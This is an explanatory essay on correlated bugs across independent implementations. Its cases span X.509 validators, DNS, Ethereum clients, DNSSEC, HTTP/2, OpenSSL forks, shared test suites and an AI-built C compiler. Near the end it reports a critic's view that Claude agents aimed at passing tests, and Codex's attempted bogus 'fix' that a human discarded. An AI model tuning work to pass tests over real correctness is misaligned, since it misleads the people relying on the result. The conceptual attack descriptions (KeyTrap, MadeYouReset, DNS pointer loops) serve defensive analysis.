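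ARMOR is the most thorough formal version so far. Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) wrote it mostly in Agda, a language in which programmers can also prove that their code meets a formal description. They proved, for instance, that ARMOR accepts every certificate that fits their description of the format and no others. They then tested it against 11 open-source libraries on random samples from four million certificates, and it agreed with most of the libraries at least 99.48% of the time.

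If all 11 libraries were wrong about a certificate and ARMOR was right, ARMOR would disagree with every one of them. Some of the libraries agreed with ARMOR 99.48% of the time, so bugs shared by all 11 can have affected at most 0.52% of the sampled certificates, provided that ARMOR itself was right about them. This does not limit the number of rules that all 11 libraries break, because ignoring a rule that few certificates violate would barely change the agreement figure.

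Most of the remaining disagreements arose because ARMOR followed RFC 5280 more strictly than the other libraries or covered parts of it that they did not support. But in five cases ARMOR was wrong, because its developers had described one of the checks inaccurately. As with CompCert, the proof does not cover mistakes in the description, which is partly why Debnath and colleagues tested ARMOR against existing libraries. But if they had misread a rule in the same way as the other libraries' developers, the proofs would still have succeeded and all 12 programs would have agreed.

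### Rules with more than one reading

Some passages of RFC 5280 have no single correct reading to formalise. Debnath and colleagues point out that one passage requires a certificate's serial number to be positive, which excludes zero, but also tells CAs to make it non-negative, which allows zero. Two libraries could disagree about a serial number of zero, and each developer could cite the text in support.

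The 20-byte limit on serial numbers is also unclear. *DRLGENCERT* gives two possible readings of the rule. Either a CA's own certificate must not have a longer serial number, or a CA must not issue certificates with longer ones. On the second reading, GnuTLS, NSS and OpenSSL all violate the rule. Whether the three libraries share a bug therefore depends on which reading is correct, and their agreement does not settle that.

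RFC 5280 requires CAs to give validity dates in Greenwich Mean Time, but does not specify how clients should handle a certificate that uses another time zone. Chau and colleagues found that mbedTLS and wolfSSL rejected such certificates, while MatrixSSL, axTLS and PolarSSL ignored the time zone and assumed Greenwich time. They counted neither behavior as noncompliance. The RFC also requires some checks without specifying whether the library or the application should perform them, so a check missing from a library may be a bug, or the developers may have left it to the application.

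### Departures on purpose

Most validators depart from the standards intentionally, often for security or to keep working with older systems, according to Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict*. Trail of Bits' *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024) notes that the public web has a second set of rules besides RFC 5280, the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. Testing validators against a formal version of RFC 5280 alone would therefore flag some deliberate choices as errors.

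Lin and colleagues therefore designed Verdict, a verified validator, to let users supply the policy it enforces. Larisch, Aqeel and colleagues had earlier proposed writing such policies in a logic programming language, separately from the code that carries them out. Separating the two makes it easier to see which departures are part of a library's policy, though the policy itself may still be a bad one.

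A shared bug is by definition a mistake, so intentional departures from RFC 5280 don't count. If every library broke one of its rules on purpose, all of them would be noncompliant, but it would be misleading to say that testing had missed a bug. The developers' replies to Chau and colleagues help distinguish the two. The developers of axTLS and MatrixSSL accepted that their handling of two-digit years was wrong and corrected it. The mbedTLS developers, by contrast, said they had no plans to support name constraints and suggested that application developers could add the check themselves. This explains the omission, but the library still accepts certificates that the CA had no authority to issue.

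MatrixSSL ignored the hours and minutes in validity dates because many small devices have no reliable clock. Its developers told Chau and colleagues that "having date set correctly is difficult enough". The library also used local time instead of Greenwich time, probably because some of those devices lacked a function to get Greenwich time. By then, people were also using MatrixSSL on ordinary computers, which have that function, and the developers agreed to switch to Greenwich time wherever it was available.

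## How does one specification lead many implementers to the same mistake?

Programmers who work independently still read the same specification, so a fault in it can reach every implementation. This can happen in four ways. A sentence may have two readings, like the passage in RFC 5280 that both forbids and allows a serial number of zero. The text may leave out a case, as C99 did with `INT_MIN % -1`. Implementers may copy an incorrect example or incorrect pseudocode (a program sketched for human readers). A rule may also be clear but cause harm when everyone follows it.

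An ambiguous sentence in a specification is easiest to notice when implementers split evenly between its readings. If nearly all of them choose the wrong reading, nobody may realise that the sentence was ambiguous.

Developers also run conformance tests, which check a single implementation against the specification. People write these tests from the same text, so its faults can end up in the tests too.

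| Fault in the specification | Do the faulty implementations comply? | Can a conformance test reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence with two readings | On one reading | Only if the test's author chose the right reading |
| A missing case | The text doesn't settle it | Only if the test's author thought of the case |
| A wrong example or wrong pseudocode | With the example, though perhaps not with the rest of the text | Only if the expected result came from somewhere else |
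| A clear but harmful rule | Yes | No, because the harmful behaviour passes |

### A pointer that points to itself

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into network addresses. Its specification, RFC 1035, dates from 1987. In a DNS message, a name is a series of labels, each preceded by its length, with a zero byte at the end. The name www.example.com becomes 3 www 7 example 3 com 0, which takes 17 bytes.

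DNS replies often contain the same name several times, so RFC 1035 lets the sender replace the repeated part with a two-byte pointer to an earlier copy. The first two bits of the pointer are ones, and the other 14 give the position of the copy, counted in bytes from the start of the message. Suppose www.example.com starts at byte 12, just after the message header, so its "example.com" part starts at byte 16. Later in the message, mail.example.com can be written as the length byte 4, the letters "mail" and a pointer to byte 16, which takes 7 bytes instead of 18.

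RFC 1035 describes the pointer as leading to a prior occurrence of the name but does not explain what a program should do with a pointer that leads somewhere else. An attacker can put a pointer to byte 40 at byte 40, and a program that simply follows pointers will loop forever. Security Affairs describes a flaw of this kind, in which the software did not check whether a pointer led to the position it was already reading.

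Adding that one check is not enough, because an attacker can use two pointers that lead to each other. Requiring every pointer to lead backwards is not enough either. If a one-letter label occupies bytes 40 and 41, and a pointer at byte 42 leads back to byte 40, the program reads the same label again and again. A safe rule is that each pointer must lead to a position before the start of the labels the program has just read. Each jump then leads to a lower position, so the program has to stop. The program must also check that the pointer stays inside the message and that the full name does not exceed RFC 1035's limit of 255 bytes, or an attacker may be able to make it read or overwrite other memory.

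In 2021 the security companies Forescout and JSOF published research on how TCP/IP stacks, the software devices use to communicate over the Internet, handle compressed names. CISA's *NAME:WRECK DNS Vulnerabilities* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists nine vulnerabilities in at least four stacks: FreeBSD, IPNet, NetX and Nucleus NET. Not all nine concern compression, and Tenable's *NAME:WRECK nine DNS vulnerabilities found in four open source TCP/IP stacks* explains that four of the Nucleus NET vulnerabilities were by-products of the research.

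News reports differ on how many stacks were vulnerable. Dark Reading's *DNS Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Internet-Connected Devices to Attack* reports four out of eight, while The Record's *NAME:WRECK vulnerabilities impact millions of smart and industrial devices* reports seven out of 15. The larger count includes three stacks whose compression bugs were already known from earlier projects. Dos Santos (2021) names these as Treck, picoTCP and uIP in *The Cost of Complexity*, his slides for a security conference. He also suggests leaving compression out to avoid bugs, as the developers of another stack, Nut/Net, had done.

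dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, in *NAME:WRECK*, the full research report, list six recurring mistakes, including failures to check pointers and the lengths of names. The four Forescout researchers then turned their findings into RFC 9267. In it, Dashevskyi, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in DNS RR Processing*, describe the common flaws and note where they violate RFC 1035. RFC 9267 is informational and does not change the standard, so a developer who reads only RFC 1035 will still find no list of checks.

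SC Media attributes the flaws to a common misinterpretation of the DNS standards, but the missing pointer check seems more like an omission. A developer can understand how compression works and write a program that reads every valid message correctly, yet never consider an invalid pointer.

Comparing stacks could have revealed these flaws, since about half of the 15 did not have them. A tester can also detect a hang or crash without any comparison. Either way, the tester has to send malformed pointers, because the faulty and sound stacks would agree on ordinary messages. According to Duo, the researchers said that compression had caused problems for implementers for 20 years. The published counts don't show how many stacks fail on the same message, so seven is an upper limit on the number that share any one bug.

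### Three clients and an empty list

In February 2025, a missing case in a specification made several programs give the same wrong answer while voting on a live network. Ethereum is a public network of computers that keep a common record of transactions, grouped into blocks. Separate teams write the programs, called *clients*, that these computers run. *Validators* lock up some of Ethereum's currency, ether, as a stake and vote on which blocks to accept. This resembles N-version programming, except that each validator normally relies on one client to process transactions and the votes are weighted by stake.

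To become a validator, a user sends ether to a program on the network called the deposit contract, which records each deposit as an event. *EIP-6110* (Kalinin, Ryan and Davies, 2022) specifies how clients should find these deposits. A client searches each block for events from the deposit contract's address and puts the deposits in a list. If its list differs from the one the block commits to, the client must reject the block.

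EIP-6110 gives the deposit contract's address only for the main network, but the contract has other addresses on the test networks where developers try out upgrades. According to ETH Daily's summary, *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, the developers of the Besu client found that the specification left out the test networks' addresses and that client teams had no way to check their settings against one another. The common test suite, Ethereum Execution Spec Tests, also uses the main network's address for EIP-6110, so a client could presumably pass with the wrong address for a test network.

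Developers activated the rule on the Holesky test network on February 24, 2025, as part of the Pectra upgrade. Soon afterwards, a validator proposed a block that contained a deposit but did not list it. The five main clients that process transactions handled the block as follows.

| Client | Deposit address for Holesky | Its own list for the block | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erigon, Reth | Correct | Contains the deposit | Reject |
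| Geth | Not set | Empty | Accept |
| Besu | The main network's | Empty | Accept |
| Nethermind | Incorrect | Empty | Accept |

Geth's developers confirmed in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that the address was missing. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some clients used an address of all zeros and others used the main network's. The wrong addresses therefore differed, but all three clients gave the same wrong answer because none of them checked the contract that received Holesky's deposits, so they all found nothing.

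Unrelated errors seldom produce the same long output, but here nearly every wrong address produced the same empty list. Comparing the addresses would have revealed much more than comparing the lists. Geth and Besu both found no deposits in the block, but checking their settings would have shown that one had no address and the other had the main network's.

### A vote that went wrong

On Holesky, comparing clients exposed the bug, but majority voting picked the wrong result. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that Erigon and Reth rejected the block, users began to report errors, and developers traced the cause within an hour. The developers could side with the minority clients because the contract's true address on Holesky was easy to look up.

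A tester who picked three of the five clients at random would have missed the fault only if all three were faulty, which is true of one of the ten possible groups. A majority vote would have been wrong in seven of the ten. A tester who picked two clients at random would have missed the fault 30% of the time.

The actual vote was even more lopsided, because most validators ran one of the three faulty clients. When more than two-thirds of the stake on Ethereum votes for a checkpoint, it becomes *justified*. A further round of voting can make it *final*, after which the network should never reverse it. EtherWorld reports that the invalid chain became justified but not final. Three days after the failure, Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation said that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. Some validators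 had shut down or changed sides by then, so this figure does not give the exact split on the original block.

ChainSafe, which develops an Ethereum client itself, was among the misled voters. Its *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes how its validators, with about 6% of the eligible ether, all used Geth and voted with the majority for the invalid chain. It also cites the Ethereum Foundation's root cause analysis, which attributed the failure to the incorrectly configured address and found that most clients had accepted the faulty block. The Lighthouse team shut down its validators quickly enough to avoid voting for the invalid chain.

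Correcting the address was quick, but reversing the vote was much harder. Clients that handle the voting follow the chain with the most support, so even computers with the correction had trouble finding the valid one. Ethereum also deters cheating by penalizing contradictory votes, which is called *slashing*, so honest validators on Holesky who had voted for the invalid chain risked the penalty if they switched to the valid one.

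Two days after the failure, the valid chain was producing only 12 to 25% of the expected blocks, according to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. On February 28, developers asked validators to switch to it and accept the penalty, and EtherWorld estimates that about 400,000 of them were slashed. The network recovered, but Beiko (2025) explained in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that removing all the departing validators would take about a year. The developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, to test the full life of a validator without waiting.

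*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes splitting control of each validator among several operators who run different clients. If too few of them agree on a checkpoint, the validator abstains. This raises the number of matching answers needed before the system acts, which can help when the operators' clients disagree. But the article's example of a diverse group uses Geth, Nethermind and Besu, and on Holesky all three would have agreed on the invalid block. The article lists the failure of these three clients among the proposal's limitations.

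Besu's developers concluded that a client should stop with an error when a setting is missing. Besu had instead filled the gap in the specification with the main network's address, which was plausible but wrong. If all three clients had refused to run without an explicit address for Holesky, the developers would probably have noticed the gap before any validator voted. Besu's developers also want the client teams to use a shared configuration. That would prevent each team from making its own mistake, but an error in the shared configuration would affect all the clients.

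### Pseudocode without a filter

Nine days later, developers activated Pectra on another test network, Sepolia. This time many clients could not include transactions in their blocks, according to *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025), published the same day.

Only holders of a special token can make deposits on Sepolia, so each deposit produces two events from the deposit contract, one for the deposit and one for the token transfer. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, van der Wijden (2025), a Geth developer, explains that Geth required every event from the contract to contain 576 bytes of deposit data. When it processed a token transfer with only 32 bytes, it reported an error, and the network began to fill with empty blocks.

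The pseudocode in EIP-6110 now includes a step that skips every event except deposits, and the explanation mentions Sepolia's extra event. Kalinin and colleagues probably added this step after the failure. If so, the earlier pseudocode was wrong for Sepolia, and a client that followed it exactly would have failed. The evidence that a wrong example caused the Sepolia failure is weaker than the evidence that a missing address caused the one on Holesky, because Geth's developers could have made the same mistake without copying the pseudocode.

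Anyone could see the empty blocks, so finding this fault did not require comparing clients. Developers identified the cause within minutes, and validators restored normal service about six and a half hours after the upgrade. But Beiko explained that the fault could not occur with the main network's contract, so tests on that contract would not have exposed it.

### Resolvers that try too hard

KeyTrap is an attack on programs that do exactly what the specification's authors intended. When a bug comes from a missing case or a wrong example in the specification, a developer can at least argue that the authors did not intend the program's behavior.

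DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS to prevent forged replies. A *resolver* looks up names for users, and a validating resolver also checks the signatures. Each signature carries a *key tag*, a 16-bit number that indicates which public key to use. Different keys can have the same tag, so RFC 4035, part of the DNSSEC standard since 2005, requires the resolver to try every matching key until one works or none are left. RFC 6840, an update from 2013, recommends that resolvers reject the data only if every signature fails.

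Both rules keep DNS working even if some keys are incorrect, misconfigured or of an unsupported type, according to *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024), the paper that introduced KeyTrap. Without these rules, one bad key could make a website unreachable.

An attacker can exploit this behavior by creating many keys with the same tag and many signatures that match none of them. With *k* keys and *s* signatures, the resolver has to make *k* × *s* attempts before it stops, so a hundred of each require 10,000 attempts. The paper reports that a single DNS packet could increase the number of processor instructions by a factor of two million and stall some resolvers for up to 16 hours.

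The researchers reported KeyTrap confidentially on November 2, 2023, more than 18 years after RFC 4035 appeared, and then worked with all the major vendors on fixes. The abstract does not give the number of vulnerable resolvers, but the vendors shared the DNSSEC design, and the industry assigned one identifier to the vulnerabilities in the protocol itself.

Comparing the resolvers' answers would not have revealed the flaw, because rejecting the data is correct when every signature is invalid, even if it takes hours. Comparing the time taken could have revealed it, since only some resolvers stalled for as long as 16 hours, but the tester would have needed a packet containing many keys with the same 16-bit tag. Two random keys share a tag only about once in 65,536 pairs, so a generator that picks keys at random would almost never produce a large group of matching ones. A tester who discards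 slow runs, as Yang and colleagues did with their five-second limit for compiled programs, could also discard the evidence.

A conformance test would have made matters worse, because it might provide several matching keys with the correct one last, and a resolver that gave up early to save time would fail. To defend against KeyTrap, vendors have to depart from the rule by limiting the number of attempts. Choosing these limits was difficult, and the researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in proposed patches.

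A formal version of the standard has the same weakness as the conformance test. Developers could describe DNSSEC in logic, as Debnath and colleagues did for RFC 5280 with ARMOR, and prove that a resolver tries every matching key. The proof would still hold for a resolver that stalls for 16 hours. To find the fault, they would also have to state a limit on the work one packet can cause, and the standard contained no such limit.

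### Two ways to cancel a request

Two attacks on HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, also exploit behaviour that the specification permits. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, each on its own *stream*. A server can limit how many streams are open at once, often to about a hundred. The browser can cancel a request by sending a reset message, which closes the stream and stops it counting towards the limit.

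In Rapid Reset, an attacker repeatedly sends a request and immediately cancels it. Only a handful of streams are open at any time, but the server may already have started work on each request, and that work can continue after the cancellation. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed the attack in October 2023, after attackers had used it. The developers of many servers responded by adding code that counts a client's cancellations and closes the connection if they are too frequent.

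MadeYouReset, which researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed in August 2025, gets around this defence by making the server cancel the requests. The attacker sends a valid request and then breaks a rule on the same stream. For example, the attacker can increase the amount of data the server may send by zero bytes, when HTTP/2 requires an increase of at least one. The server must treat this as an error and reset the stream. The stream again stops counting towards the limit while the server continues to work on the request.

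The basic weakness had been in HTTP/2 since it became a standard in 2015, about eight years before Rapid Reset became public and ten before MadeYouReset did. Both attacks affected servers from several vendors, including the Java programs Tomcat, Jetty and Netty. The specification is only partly responsible, because it includes general advice that servers track and limit the use of features an attacker could abuse. A server can comply with the specification and still protect itself by counting unfinished work instead of open streams.

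Comparing the messages that servers send would not have revealed MadeYouReset, because resetting the stream is the correct response. A conformance test for the zero-byte rule checks for that reset. To find the problem, a tester would have to measure how much work continues after the stream closes, which the standard's limit on open streams does not cover.

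## How do shared code and shared test suites produce shared bugs?

Even when the specification is clear, two programs can have the same bug because they contain the same code or because their developers debugged them with the same tests.

### Forks and reused parts

A *fork* is a copy of a program's source code that another group then develops separately. For example, the OpenBSD project's LibreSSL and Google's BoringSSL are both forks of OpenSSL from 2014. A new fork has all the bugs of the original. Each group then fixes some of the old bugs and adds new ones.

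Comparing a fork with the original can reveal bugs introduced in the fork, but not bugs it inherited unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that the heavily patched version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a comparison, treating a signed 1 as larger than an unsigned 255. The original GCC did not have this bug, so testing the two compilers against each other on that code would have revealed it.

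If two separately written programs each have a 30% chance of containing a certain mistake, both will contain it 9% of the time. If the second program is instead a fork of the first, and its developers have fixed 10% of the inherited mistakes, both will contain it 27% of the time.

Compilers can also share a part without being forks. Edison Design Group (EDG) sells a C++ front end, the part of a compiler that reads the source code. Its customers add the optimisers, back ends and libraries, which EDG doesn't make, and sell the result under their own names. EDG's *Who Are Our Customers?* gives 183 commercial licensees as of January 2017, some of whom don't want their names published. A tester may therefore be unable to find out whether two commercial compilers share a front end.

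Some customers license EDG's front end for tools that only analyse source code, so the number of licensees is not the number of compilers that use it. Microsoft, for example, uses it for suggestions in its code editor but compiles C++ with its own front end.

A company that designs a new language or processor can write only the missing part of its compiler and take the rest from an existing one, commonly LLVM. Yang and colleagues could trace 159 LLVM bugs to a part of the compiler, and 75 of these were in the middle end and 74 in the back end. Another compiler built on the same version of LLVM could have inherited all 149. A company that wrote a back end for its own processor would have avoided the 74 back-end bugs but not the 75 in the middle end.

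These bugs can reach compilers for other languages. Azul Systems' Java compiler, Falcon, is built on LLVM. In the forum discussion *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, an Azul developer wrote that the company continuously runs random Java programs through Falcon and regularly finds new LLVM bugs, along with a few long-standing ones.

### One square root in three libraries

In February 2022, Tavis Ormandy of Google reported a bug in an OpenSSL function that calculates square roots in modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the *modulus*. For instance, 3 is a square root of 2 modulo 7, because 3 × 3 = 9, and 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

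OpenSSL needs these square roots for certificates whose public key is a point on an elliptic curve. To save space, the certificate can give one coordinate of the point and a hint about the other, which OpenSSL then computes by taking a square root.

OpenSSL's function for computing modular square roots uses the Tonelli–Shanks algorithm, which requires a prime modulus. One step squares a number repeatedly until the result is 1. Modulo 17, which is prime, 4 becomes 16 and then 1. Modulo 9, which is not prime, 4 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 4, so the result never reaches 1. With some non-prime moduli, OpenSSL's function looped forever.

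Standard curves have suitable moduli, but an old certificate format lets senders describe their own curve. RFC 5480 forbids this format, but OpenSSL accepted it. An attacker could therefore hang a program by sending it a certificate with a non-prime modulus. A program reads the certificate before verifying its signature (OpenSSL, 2022), so the attacker did not need a certificate authority to sign it.

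Both forks had the bug, known as CVE-2022-0778, but only one was vulnerable to the certificate.

| Library | Bug in the square root function | Hangs on the malicious certificate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Yes | Yes |
| LibreSSL | Yes | Yes |
| BoringSSL | Yes | No |

LibreSSL's release notes mention a malicious certificate that causes an infinite loop but don't name the function. They credit Ormandy and David Benjamin of Google, who also helped write OpenSSL's fix. CVELogic's *CVE-2022-0778* shows that Alpine Linux lists LibreSSL packages under the same identifier, so the two libraries almost certainly had the same bug.

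BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2022) confirms that BoringSSL had the bug too. But BoringSSL rejects certificates that define their own curves, so a certificate could not pass a bad modulus to the square root function. An application could still hang if it passed an untrusted curve or modulus to the library directly.

Since all three libraries had the bug, it was probably in OpenSSL before LibreSSL and BoringSSL forked from it and survived for nearly eight more years. A tester who tried the certificate on OpenSSL and LibreSSL would have seen both hang. Adding BoringSSL to the test would have revealed a discrepancy, because its developers had changed the code around the bug, but a tester who called the three square root functions directly would have found no difference.

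The shared code also made the bug easier to fix. On March 15, OpenSSL and LibreSSL both released fixed versions, 19 days after Ormandy reported the bug to OpenSSL, and BoringSSL's developers imported the fix. If the three groups had made similar mistakes in their own code, each would have had to find its mistake and write its own fix.

### Counting code families

A *code family* is a group of implementations descended from, or built on, the same code. The number of families in a comparison is usually more informative than the number of products. The nine TLS implementations that Chau and colleagues tested belong to four families. If each family independently had a 30% chance of containing a certain mistake and every member kept it, all nine would contain it with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A tester who treated them as nine separate programs would calculate 0.3⁹, which is about 400 times too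 low.

A compiler's parts can belong to different families, as in these examples.

| Compiler | Front end | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | GCC | GCC |
| Clang | Clang | LLVM |
| Intel's older C++ compiler | EDG | Intel |
| Intel's newer C++ compiler | Clang | LLVM |
| NVIDIA's CUDA compiler | EDG | LLVM |

These five products use three front ends and three optimisers between them. Intel's two compilers share neither part. NVIDIA's compiler has the same front end as one of them and the same optimiser as the other.

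If all three compilers built on LLVM contain the same LLVM bug, they outvote the other two. If each optimiser gets one vote, GCC and Intel's older compiler outvote LLVM two to one. For mistakes in reading the source code, the tester should count one vote for each front end.

For a useful count, the tester therefore lists every part that handles the input or output, records where each implementation got it, and counts each part's different origins. If a part has only one origin, a bug in it will usually cause no discrepancy. BoringSSL was an exception because other code kept the harmful input from reaching the bug.

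Shared code includes the tools and libraries that a program calls. Compilers with no code in common may still rely on the same assembler to produce machine instructions and the same C library to print results. If the library's printing function were wrong, a test program could print the same wrong checksum whichever compiler built it.

CompCert relied on the assembler to catch one of its bugs. It sometimes generated an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. Its developers had left this limit out of their formal description of the processor because they assumed the assembler would reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the bug never led to a wrong result. If the assembler had silently truncated the numbers instead, a program compiled with CompCert could have gone wrong, and any other compiler relying on the assembler for the same check could have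 failed in the same way.

Many products include OpenSSL. The vulnerability database page *CVE-2022-0778* links the square root bug to security notices for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and for a package that supplies OpenSSL to programs written in Rust. A JavaScript program and a Rust program could therefore hang on the same certificate, even though someone comparing them might reasonably think they shared no code.

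LibreTLS takes the part of LibreSSL that applications call and connects it to OpenSSL. According to june's announcement of *LibreTLS 3.5.1*, this part did not change in the release that fixed the infinite loop. Users of LibreTLS therefore needed a corrected OpenSSL, although most of LibreTLS's own code comes from LibreSSL.

### Debugging two programs with one test suite

Two programs with no common code can become more alike when developers debug them with the same tests. Popov and Littlewood extended the difficulty model to show this. In their notation, ξ(*x*, *T*) is the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on input *x* after its developers have fixed every fault that test suite *T* reveals. The average over all the suites they might have used is ζ(*x*). If two versions each get their own randomly generated suite, then

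P(both fail on *x*) = ζ(*x*)².

If both get the same suite, then

P(both fail on *x*) = ζ(*x*)² + Var(ξ(*x*, *T*)),

where the variance is over possible suites. It is zero only if every suite would be equally effective on that input, which Popov and Littlewood considered unrealistic.

Suppose 40% of versions fail on some input because of the same fault, and a test suite has a 20% chance of missing this fault. After testing, a single version fails on that input with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With separate suites, two versions both fail with probability 0.08² = 0.0064. With a shared suite, both fail if both had the fault and the suite missed it, which has probability 0.4² × 0.2 = 0.032, five times as high.

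A better suite increases this ratio. With a common suite that misses the fault only 2% of the time, joint failures are a tenth as frequent as before, but 50 times as frequent as with separate suites that have the same miss rate. The better suite still makes the programs fail less often, but when one fails, the other is more likely to fail as well.

Whether the fault remains in one version or both also matters to a tester who plans to compare the programs later. The table below shows what happens to a fault that both versions start with, if each suite has a 20% chance of missing it.

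| Testing | Fixed in both | Fixed in one | Fixed in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suite for both versions | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| A separate suite for each version | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Both suites for both versions | 96% | 0% | 4% |

If the developers fix the fault in only one version, a later comparison can reveal it in the other. If they fix it in neither, both versions give the same wrong output and the comparison doesn't detect the fault.

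Popov and Littlewood argued that when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, developers should combine the two suites and run both on both versions. They said that this improves the reliability of the pair unless the second suite finds nothing. The table contains an exception, in which adding the second suite lowers each version's chance of keeping the fault from 20% to 4%, but the chance that both keep it stays at 4%. The pair does become more reliable if the versions fail on the same input because of two different faults. When tests take more work to run than to write, Popov and Littlewood's results favour a separate suite for each version.

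The model assumes that testers recognise every failure, that developers fix every fault correctly, and that both versions come from the same development method. If the methods differ, the variance becomes a covariance, which could be negative, so a common test suite might reduce joint failures. Popov and Littlewood did not know what would cause this.

### Knight and Leveson's separate tests

Knight and Leveson used separate sets of 200 acceptance tests to avoid filtering out common faults. In Popov and Littlewood's model, however, separate tests lead to fewer joint failures on average than a common set. Both can be right, because the average combines two very different outcomes.

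Suppose ten programs have the same fault, which makes them fail on 1% of random inputs. A set of 200 random tests misses it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If all ten developers use the same set, there is an 87% chance that they all find the fault and a 13% chance that none do. If each developer uses a separate set, one or two of the programs will typically still have the fault after testing.

On average, the same number of programs keep the fault in both cases, but the common set leaves about six pairs of faulty programs (45 × 0.134), while separate sets leave about 0.8 (45 × 0.134²). An experimenter who runs the experiment once with a common set will probably see no trace of the fault, which is what Knight and Leveson wanted to avoid. Their choice of separate sets can't explain why they found so many joint failures, since on average it would have reduced them.

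The choice made less difference for the rarer faults typical of the finished programs. A fault that causes failure on 0.07% of inputs, the programs' average failure rate, goes undetected by 200 random tests 87% of the time.

The students' work was not completely separate, because they all received the same fifteen worked examples for debugging. When a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to everyone. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating a shared clarification as a small shared test suite, since it can remove the same mistake from every program.

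### When a random generator becomes a common test suite

Developers have traditionally tested C compilers with fixed suites of programs, which Yang and colleagues considered inadequate. When they added random programs to the existing suites for GCC and LLVM, coverage of the compilers' code hardly increased, yet the random programs found bugs that the suites had missed. The suites ran the faulty code, but not with the unusual combinations of language features that made it fail.

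Csmith then became part of the developers' routine. One LLVM developer wrote in the forum discussion that he uses it before submitting each change. In the million-program experiment, the share of programs that LLVM miscompiled fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002%, or two programs, in version 2.8. Developers had fixed many bugs that Csmith found between the two versions, but they had also made other changes.

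Compilers can still contain many bugs when Csmith programs almost never make them fail. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator stops finding bugs when its biases keep it from testing certain parts of the compiler. After Csmith had apparently reached this point with GCC and LLVM, other researchers found many more bugs by other methods. In the forum discussion, a member of one such project, based at ETH Zurich, said it had found 1,602 bugs in the two compilers and that developers had fixed 1,007 of them. Livinskii and colleagues wrote a new generator, YARPGen. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports that its second version found 122 bugs in GCC, LLVM and other compilers.

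GCC and LLVM had therefore both become good at compiling the kinds of programs Csmith generates. Both still had bugs elsewhere, though not necessarily the same ones.

### A C compiler debugged against GCC

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler written by its language model Claude. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of the model worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler, CCC, has about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

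Tests guided almost all of this work. The agents worked through existing compiler test suites, and CCC eventually passed 99% of most of them, including GCC's "torture tests". When the agents moved on to Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug, because Linux is one very large program. Carlini then used GCC as the reference. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with CCC. If the resulting system worked, the files compiled with CCC were not the problem. If it failed, the script switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause.

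This method finds a CCC bug only if using CCC instead of GCC makes Linux fail. If both compilers make the same mistake in a file, switching between them does not reveal it. In the demonstration, GCC's assembler and linker also produced the final program, so comparing CCC with GCC could not have revealed errors in those tools. Anthropic's *CCC*, the description published with the code, states that the compiler now has its own assembler and linker.

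The high pass rates were a poor predictor of how CCC would handle unfamiliar programs. Regehr (2026) cites a user's report that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. He then ran YARPGen himself, shortened each failing program and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix CCC, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, CCC compiled about 200,000 YARPGen programs without an error, and then about 200,000 from Csmith.

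The YARPGen result is the stronger evidence because YARPGen computes each program's expected output while generating the program. Unlike Csmith, it can therefore expose a bug that CCC, GCC and LLVM all share. But both generators cover only part of C, and Regehr had no doubt that CCC had more bugs outside that part.

Most of the 11 bugs involved the rules for converting between number types. One of Regehr's shortened programs divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3. Read as a signed 32-bit number, the same bits represent −937,475,291. One of the bugs made CCC choose a division method that works only for numbers in the signed range. Regehr thought that most of the bugs looked like mistakes by someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and he did not recall ever finding one like that in GCC.

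In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, judged that the agents had aimed at passing tests and that CCC would not work well beyond its test suite. That was true of the compiler as published. But 11 corrections were enough for it to handle 400,000 new programs, which would be unlikely if its whole design had depended on the tests.

Lattner also concluded from the design that the model had learned from the source code of GCC and LLVM and had in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. This makes it hard to assign CCC to a code family. A translation can repeat a mistake in the logic of an optimisation without copying any of the original text. Neither Lattner nor Regehr reports such a case, and the 11 corrected bugs are not examples, because Codex used GCC and LLVM as the reference for correct behaviour. One way to look for inherited mistakes would be to run CCC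 on programs that triggered LLVM bugs fixed long ago.

Regehr's corrections made CCC more like GCC and LLVM. This improves CCC where those two are right, but it could also introduce mistakes they share, unless YARPGen's own prediction exposed them. In one case, Codex tried to "fix" CCC for a program with undefined behaviour, and Regehr noticed and discarded the change. A developer who supervised Codex less closely could easily copy another compiler's arbitrary choice and treat it as a correction.

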